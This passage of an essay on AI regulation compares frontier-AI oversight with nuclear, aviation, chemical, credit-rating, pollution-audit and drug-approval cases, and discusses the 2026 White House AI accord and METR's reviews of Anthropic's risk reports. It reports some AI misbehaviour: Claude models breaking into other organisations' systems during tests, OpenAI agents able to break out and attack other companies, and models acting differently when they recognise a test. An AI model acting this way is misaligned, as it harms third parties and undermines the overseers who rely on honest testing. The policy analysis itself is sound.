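The closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. They increased generation from hard coal by 28.5 terawatt-hours, generation from gas by 8.3 and net imports by 10.2. Jarvis and colleagues combined the extra generation with each plant's emissions and research on the health effects of air pollution. They estimated that the added pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year.

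The estimated total cost of the nuclear phase-out was about $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for lives lost, $1.8 billion for higher carbon emissions and $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity production. Avoiding nuclear accidents and waste saved only about $0.2 billion a year.

The death estimate is less certain than it looks. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near power plants instead of reported emissions, the value of the lives lost fell to $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths. They preferred the higher figure because it covered more pollutants and accounted better for how pollution spreads. The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), puts the total cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, which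 campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths in total.

The risk of another Fukushima does not seem to justify even the lower costs. One estimate puts the cost of that accident as high as $750 billion. If closing ten reactors costs $12 billion a year, it is worthwhile only if it prevents an accident of that size about once every 60 years. If it costs €3 billion a year, it would have to prevent one roughly every 200 years. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 1,000 years.

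The study takes the growth of wind and solar power as given, so it may have missed some benefits of the phase-out if opposition to nuclear power helped win public support for renewable energy. Germany could have reduced the deaths by closing coal plants faster, but the government chose to close the reactors first, which probably caused deaths.

In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of German residents supported the nuclear phase-out, even though it increased deaths from air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident and think less about air pollution. Doctors cannot tell which heart attacks the extra pollution caused, so nobody could name the people it killed, whereas television had shown Fukushima's reactor buildings exploding. The phase-out was a success as an exercise of democratic control, because the government did what most voters wanted.

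The companies that owned the reactors opposed the closures, but they also owned coal and gas plants, which became more profitable when electricity prices rose. The families living near the coal and gas plants did not organise to save the reactors. Mancur Olson's theory explains part of this, since each family faced a small risk and could not easily connect that risk to a distant reactor.

### Social media: an advertiser boycott and a late reckoning

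Social media companies earn their money from advertisers, who pay for users' attention, while users pay nothing and so cannot withhold money. In July 2020 civil rights groups organised a month-long advertiser boycott of Facebook, called Stop Hate for Profit, to make it act against hate speech. More than 1,000 advertisers joined publicly, including some very large brands.

The 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook had little effect on its revenue. Hsu and Lutz (2020) reported in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* that the company had more than nine million advertisers, and that the 100 biggest spenders paid it $221.4 million between 1 and 29 July, 12% less than a year earlier. That fall of about $30 million was about 0.14% of Facebook's revenue for the whole quarter, which was $21.47 billion according to Adweek. Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect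 on revenue* (2020) explained that most of Facebook's income came from small businesses, many of which had no equally good way to reach customers.

Facebook's revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Growth had been 29% in the same quarter of 2019, according to Fortune (2020), but the boycott was too small to explain much of the difference. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because it pushed shops online and increased their demand for advertising. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough".

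The boycott may still have had some influence. Facebook banned Holocaust denial that October, after years of defending its decision to allow it. Bad publicity and pressure from employees could have contributed to such changes even without any loss of revenue. But it is hard to argue that customers forced Facebook to change when so few left and most of those intended to return.

The government also did little to constrain social media companies. Section 230 protected platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts, and Congress never passed a general privacy law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations, a record at the time. Facebook's shares rose when news of the fine came out, probably because investors had feared something worse. Schonander and MacCarthy note that many people credit this light regulation with making the modern internet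 possible. Its supporters can point to large benefits, including free services used by billions of people.

Employees and courts exposed more about social media companies than advertisers had. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Families and state governments sued. Their lawyers avoided Section 230, which generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, by arguing that the companies had built a defective product, such as an app whose design kept children scrolling late into the night.

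Several American courts accepted this kind of argument. Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026 was about 600 times the fall in spending by Facebook's biggest advertisers during the boycott. According to Schonander and MacCarthy, the EU's highest court has also narrowed platforms' protection, ruling that it does not apply where a service uses an algorithm on the information it transmits.

Other governments have limited who may use social media. In December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms removed millions of accounts within weeks, far more than any consumer campaign had achieved. It is too early to know whether Australian children are better off. Some children will get around the limit, and adults may have to give companies more personal information to prove their age. Researchers disagree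 about how much social media harms the average teenager, so governments are acting before the evidence is settled, about two decades after the products appeared.

### What carries over to AI

These cases cannot show how often regulation works, because they are not a random sample. Writers remember industries that had a disaster, a scandal or a famous law. Congress does not write reports about companies that quietly fix dangerous products, or about useful products that strict rules kept from being invented. The cases are better evidence of how each form of pressure works and where it can fail.

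Aviation's way of learning from accidents would be hard to copy for frontier models. Aircraft take years to develop, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing launched in 2011 and the FAA certified in 2017. Each type then flies for decades, so investigators can find a fault and airlines can correct it in the rest of the fleet. AI firms release new models several times a year, and a rule based on one model's failure may not fit its successor. An aircraft accident also kills at most a few hundred people, so the rest of society can learn from it, which might not be possible after an accident with a much more dangerous AI.

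Mistakes like those made in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX could plausibly happen in AI. Boeing was racing one main competitor, its engineers knew far more than officials did, and its staff had a reason to describe a new feature as a minor addition. An AI firm could similarly describe a new model as an update if a regulator required more testing for new models. Officials could reduce this risk by requiring firms to disclose all their safety tests, including the embarrassing ones, and by giving the people who check a model a duty to report dangers directly to the government.

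Another problem, suggested by car safety, is that people may use a safer AI model in riskier ways. If a new version of an AI agent made half as many serious mistakes per task, and customers responded by letting it do three times as many tasks without supervision, serious mistakes would rise by 50%. A regulator that tested only the model would still record an improvement.

Victims were also easier to identify in these industries than they may be in AI. Investigators knew the name of every passenger on the two flights, and parents could tell a court what had happened to their children. Even so, the response took months in aviation and many years in social media. When the victims were hard to identify, as with Germany's air pollution, most voters supported the policy that caused the harm. Some victims of AI will be just as hard to identify, and so will people who die because a restriction on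 AI delayed a medical treatment.

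## Self-regulation and private auditors

Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA, and the agency took some of that work back after the crashes. The six technology companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 also agreed to check their own products, but no agency can take over the checking if they do it badly.

According to NPR, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but a later AP story named Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg thought of the accord and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

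The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
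3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). It also had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company could hire an auditor a month before it has written the standards that the auditor will check.

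Trump argued that self-interest would make the accord work: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told reporters that the accord leaves firms room to innovate, including in safety. The executives also took only about a week to go from a first conversation to a signed text, while the Frontier Act waited for a hearing. Because the firms made the same promise together, each has less reason to fear that a rival will save money by skipping the audits.

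Critics replied that the firms had promised little. The firms already took some of the measures or had already promised them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The signatories and the White House also disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

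Trump also expected the companies to police each other, and Musk called this "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). But the accord gives no company the right to inspect another's models. The companies promise only to meet regularly and agree on best practices. Trump's other argument, that a failure would hurt the firm responsible, is strongest when the victims are the firm's customers. Polluters lost little business when the people they harmed were not their customers.

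A firm could make its promises more binding by adding them to its California safety plan, which the state can enforce with fines. Otherwise the accord relies on firms to comply out of goodwill or to avoid embarrassment, as other industries have done before.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws and a hostile public, and at the end of the decade their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not punish those that made none.

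Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how toxic each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership as cover, since outsiders could not tell a member that followed the codes from one that ignored them.

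Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so its members might have improved slowly even without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds.

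The difference between these results makes sense if companies used the programme mainly to protect themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. An AI firm likewise has good reason to use shared best practices to protect its models from theft, but less reason to use them to stop its customers from defrauding pensioners.

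### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

American nuclear utilities founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant.

INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who are harder to fool than a government inspector who has never run a reactor. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and grades it. INPO then shows the grades to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private meeting, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know it.

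Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence over stubborn members depended on the commission, which could close their plants. The utilities' mutual insurer added a smaller incentive by considering INPO's grades when it set premiums.

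INPO therefore had two advantages over Responsible Care. It sent inspectors instead of asking companies to grade themselves, and a company that ignored the inspectors risked losing its right to operate. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the fall in serious incidents at nuclear plants.

The utilities also had less reason to deceive each other than AI firms do. Most were regional monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, so a utility lost no sales by helping another run its reactors. Like the utilities, AI firms are few and could all suffer from one firm's disaster, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things OpenAI could use. Because of this rivalry, AI firms need outside auditors more than the utilities did.

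INPO keeps its reports confidential. This makes utilities speak more openly to its inspectors, but it also means that families near a plant cannot find out if it received a bad grade.

### When the client pays the auditor

An outside auditor that depends on its client for money has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, had this problem. Until about 1970 they earned their money from investors, who wanted accurate grades. Then they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, which wanted high grades.

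The two largest rating agencies began charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's a few years before Standard & Poor's, so the effect of the change can be studied. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the grades that both agencies gave to the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them in 1974, its grades rose to match those of Moody's.

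The conflict of interest did the most harm in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when investment banks were turning thousands of mortgages into bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take the deal to another, and a few banks brought the agencies much of their business. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. The agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, so the conflict does not explain all of this failure.

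Ratings are worthless if nobody believes them, so reputation should have made the agencies careful. The reasoning that Klein and Leffler applied to sellers explains why it may not. Suppose that an honest but unwelcome report would cost an auditor *F* in future fees from the client. A false report would cost it *R* in lost reputation and penalties if anyone found out, which happens with probability *q*. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly if

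*F* < *qR*.

Suppose an AI firm pays its auditor $10 million a year and would probably keep it for another five years. If a critical report would create a 50% chance of losing the contract, the auditor's expected loss from writing one, *F*, is $25 million, ignoring interest. If the auditor's reputation is worth $200 million and there is a 10% chance that anyone would discover a false report, the expected loss from lying, *qR*, is only $20 million, so the auditor has a reason to lie. Only six companies signed the accord, so each could easily account for a large part of an auditor's income.

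A government can change this calculation by stopping the client from dismissing its auditor, checking the auditor's work more often, or punishing false reports. Researchers tried a combination of these measures in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each factory chose its own auditor and paid it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

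- Each factory received an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let their clients pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied.

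Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The lying was therefore mostly a response to incentives, and the state could not have ended it just by expelling a few dishonest auditors.

The factories in the new system also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect without the regulator's power to close a factory or cut off its electricity.

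More inspection does not always reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator's own staff visited randomly chosen factories more than twice as often. The inspectors found more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator already knew where to find many of the worst offenders, and the extra visits mostly uncovered smaller violations that it did not punish heavily.

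The experiment tested the new auditing rules together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Copying all of them for AI would also be difficult. A re-check can catch a dishonest auditor only if people agree on what an honest one would have found. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams that test whether a frontier model would deceive its developer may honestly disagree because they use different methods. The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no single testing method to follow.

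It would be easier to copy the rules on choosing and paying auditors, because that wouldn't require settling any scientific question. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the auditors. Industries tend to resist this. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to rate certain complex bonds, but the final law left the decision to regulators, who never adopted the plan. Most issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

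### A market for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that would give private checkers public authority. It would work in four steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that they can achieve this result.
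3. Every AI firm that the law covers must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

The private regulators would compete for clients, so one that invented a cheaper or more accurate test could win business from the others. Government would not have to write technical rules that went out of date within months. Private regulators could also pay engineers more than a public agency can. The Frontier Act would similarly license organisations that assess AI firms.

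Hadfield and Freedman, whose own plan also relies on licensed private bodies, expect other pressures to support such a system. Customers could insist on verification before they buy a model, and insurers could charge less to cover verified ones. A small country without its own experts could accept models that a licensed organisation had verified elsewhere.

An AI firm could game a regulatory market by choosing the most lenient regulator, as banks did with rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. The threat works only if the government notices that a private regulator is too lenient, which is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose the government allows each firm a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a lax regulator lets its only client run a 1% chance. After ten years, there would be a 90% chance that nothing had gone wrong (0.99¹⁰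 ≈ 0.90), in which case officials who looked only at results would renew the licence.

To judge how well a private regulator prevents catastrophes, governments would have to examine its methods, which requires some of the expertise that the system was supposed to save them from hiring. They might still need fewer experts than if they tested every model themselves. For frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, they could judge private regulators by results much sooner, so the proposal suits those harms better than catastrophes.

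Random assignment would stop firms from choosing a lenient regulator but also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because a regulator with a better test would not win more clients. The government could reduce this problem by assigning more clients to the regulators that did best in re-checks. Regulators would then compete on accuracy instead of leniency, provided that the re-checks were reliable.

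Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in Trump's White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI firms can choose whether to seek certification from a private body that the government has authorised. A certified firm is protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball thinks courts are badly placed to set standards for such a general technology, because they work slowly, one case at a time, and a firm cannot control everything its customers do.

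This offer could attract firms that would oppose a compulsory scheme, but it also makes a lenient certifier very valuable to them. Suppose a firm expects to pay $500 million a year in legal claims over misuse of its models. A strict certifier would require $300 million of precautions and a lax one $50 million, and either certificate would remove the firm's liability. The firm would save $250 million a year by choosing the lax certifier over the strict one, and people harmed by criminals using its models would lose their right to sue it.

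As a safeguard, Ball proposes that a certifier lose its authority if the government finds it negligent, and that its clients then lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful clients would have a reason to avoid a careless certifier. But if one certifier served several of the largest AI firms, officials might hesitate to withdraw its authority, because doing so would expose all of those firms to lawsuits at once. The government would also probably discover the negligence only after somebody had been hurt.

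Hadfield and Freedman explain that a bill in Ohio would give firms weaker protection. If a licensed organisation had verified a firm, a court would presume that the firm had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still win by proving otherwise. This keeps more pressure on the firm, although the victim would need evidence held by the firm and its verifier.

### What METR could learn about Anthropic

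AI firms have already invited outsiders to review their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, made a detailed argument about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. It claimed, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined this argument in October.

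METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

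Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and they found gaps in the argument that an ordinary reader could not have found, but they could not establish that the evidence was complete or correct.

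An episode that summer shows why outside reviewers need complete records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting files for METR, the company found records the search had missed, and that they contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A reviewer who had seen only a report on the three known cases could not have discovered the fourth. The prospect of showing the files to outsiders also helped, because it led Anthropic to look again.

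Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Since the published review was so critical, Anthropic was evidently not using its veto to hide all criticism. But the public should be careful about drawing conclusions from published reviews when firms can veto them. If ten firms commissioned reviews and blocked the four worst, readers would see six fairly good ones and might think the whole industry was safe.

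METR avoids the rating agencies' main conflict of interest. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI firms give it access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on the firms for that access, so in the formula for an auditor's honesty, *F* would be the value of being invited back.

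The firm also decides how much a reviewer may see, and this has varied a lot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received an unredacted report and other internal material, and spoke to staff. It had less information in October 2026, then much more for a review of automated AI research that it published in November. For that review, it studied internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

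More access came with more secrecy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR acknowledged Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold the details from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

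Voluntary reviews also leave out firms that choose not to join. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but xAI did not. The accord should fill this gap if xAI hires an auditor by the end of December and gives it comparable access, but nobody can enforce either condition.

Reviewers can sometimes get a firm to change its mind. Earlier in 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). The disagreement in November was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.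 METR can publish its disagreement but cannot make Anthropic slow down. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds for automated research, and had updated them since its previous risk report.

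## Speed against accountability

METR could not make Anthropic slow down. A regulator with that power would have to decide how much delay is justified, often before anyone knows what a model will do. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. For example, city planners in 1910 could have limited the space they gave to cars, but they did not foresee the smog. Fifty years later they knew about the smog, but millions of people lived too far from work to walk.

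Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies they could correct later. By that standard, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is a safer choice than one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can still withdraw it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by delaying something useful, and the victims of delay are much harder to see. Parents of children harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened and whom to blame. If a heart patient dies in 1970 for lack of a drug that goes on sale in 1975, the family has no reason to think a regulator was involved.

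Liability can keep useful products from being developed, and no one can identify the people who would have benefited from them. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

Officials have a personal reason to approve products too slowly, since Congress is far more likely to question them about a dangerous product than about one they delayed. AI firms have an incentive to release products too early, because a delay costs them sales while other people may bear much of the harm from a rushed release.

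It can also be hard to tell whether a regulator is moving too slowly or too quickly. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that Americans were dying because they couldn't get practolol, a heart drug that British doctors already prescribed. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

### The price of slower medicines

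Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling its maker that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

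In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm the law had done. About 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year did afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier pattern to predict how many would have arrived without the law, and concluded that the law had caused the whole fall. He also looked for a benefit. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them and their sales would have dropped. He found little sign of this, and estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

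Critics replied that doctors often cannot tell from their own patients whether a drug works, so a useless drug may keep selling. The FDA's review of medicines already on sale supports them. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

Drug discovery was also slowing in countries without the new law. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. The comparison suggests that Peltzman blamed the law for too much of the decline, though the law probably caused a good part of it.

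### The price of faster medicines

By the late 1980s, people with AIDS were protesting outside the FDA about slow approvals, which made the victims of delay unusually visible. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised in return to decide most applications by a deadline. Review times roughly halved over the following decade.

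Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also added up the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even if faster review had caused all of that harm, the loss would have been at most about 56,000 years of life.

The researchers estimated the life-years saved by taking the economic value of earlier sales, at least $14 billion, and dividing it by $100,000 per year of life, rather than by counting patients whom faster approval had saved. Their figure for harm excludes drugs that injured people but stayed on sale. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide enough that faster review was probably worth it.

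In the same year, however, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. The estimates were imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the researchers published a correction after FDA staff disputed their data. A larger study by Carpenter and others in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

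These findings are compatible. The fees paid for more reviewers, so reviews could be faster without being less careful, while the deadlines seem to have led to the approval of some doubtful drugs. For AI, this is an argument for giving a regulator engineers before a deadline. The favourable balance between speed and safety may not carry over to AI, though. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but a frontier model can also harm people who never used it.

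### When slower adoption is best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. If the new technology does prove disastrous, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

The best policy for a sector is to adopt the technology once

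extra output this year > μ × λ × η × *L*,

where μ is the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes if so, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *L* is the total future loss from being stuck. In their main example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the risk of disaster and entrapment is 0.5% a year. A sector that would lose $200 billion should wait until the technology adds more than $1 billion a year to its output.

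Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. After 20 such years, μ falls from 20% to about 8%, and the same sector would need only about $0.4 billion a year in extra output if its possible loss had stayed the same. Sectors with smaller possible losses should therefore adopt the technology before riskier ones. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

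If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, which raises *L*. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, where a few years' delay matters little. This result holds only when the possible damage is larger than the technology's output. For milder dangers, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

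In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage it does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer track record. They warn that the 40- and 60-year figures depend on their assumptions. The 20% chance of disaster, for example, is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

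Gans objected to the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans assumes instead that harms appear only when the technology is used, so a society that waits learns nothing about them.

A two-period example shows how the ability to withdraw a harmful technology can make rapid adoption worthwhile. AI would bring $10 billion of benefits in each period, but there is a 40% chance that it also does $30 billion of damage in each. The first period therefore has an expected loss of $2 billion. If harm appears, the government can withdraw AI before the second period, and if none does, people can keep using it safely. With future gains discounted by 10%, the second period has an expected value of $5.4 billion. Rapid adoption therefore has an expected gain of $3.4 billion, while a cautious government that never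 tried AI would gain nothing.

The gain depends on being able to withdraw AI. If adoption is permanent, the expected loss continues into the second period and full adoption loses $3.8 billion in total. Gans finds that when the chance of harm is somewhat lower, it can be best to adopt AI partially at first and expand if nothing goes wrong.

Which of the two models fits AI better depends on the danger. Gans was writing about misinformation, lost jobs and threats to cybersecurity, which he argued resembled the harms people had feared from earlier information technology. A chatbot's bias against some borrowers may show up only after thousands of real conversations. But OpenAI learned in testing, before any customer had used its agents, that they could break out and attack other companies. For dangers like that, a developer can learn a lot without releasing the model, and releasing it sooner would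 mostly harm more people. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning from early use may justify trials in a few sectors, so the two sides are fairly close on products that a government can recall.

### What a three-month wait is worth

Neither model tells a regulator whether to hold up a particular release. The basic calculation is short. If a wait costs *C* in lost benefits and cuts the chance of a disaster from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the disaster would cost *H*, the wait is worthwhile when

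*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*.

Suppose a three-month wait costs $30 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 0.8% to 0.1%. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the wait saves an expected $35 billion, so it is worthwhile. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion, the expected saving is only $14 billion, and the regulator should let the release go ahead. The wait breaks even when the disaster would cost about $4.3 trillion.

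A second three-month wait would be a mistake even in the $5 trillion case. Only a 0.1% risk would remain after the first, so removing all of it would save $5 billion at a cost of another $30 billion. The first wait would also be a mistake if half-hearted testing lowered the risk only to 0.5%, because it would then save $15 billion, less than its $30 billion cost. A law that requires delay without specifying what the firm must do in the meantime could easily cost more than it saves.

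If a disaster could cost the firm no more than its $100 billion of assets, however, waiting would reduce its expected losses by only $0.7 billion. If waiting would also cost it $3 billion in profit, the firm will release the model.

Laboratory tests alone can't determine any of these inputs. Two engineers can agree on every test result and still disagree about how long to wait because one thinks a disaster would cost $5 trillion and the other thinks $2 trillion. Part of that disagreement is about how to value lives, or how much a stranger's safety should count against a patient's earlier treatment, and engineers have no special authority to decide that for everyone else. But a public decision on such questions may take longer than the wait itself.

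### How fast firms and governments act

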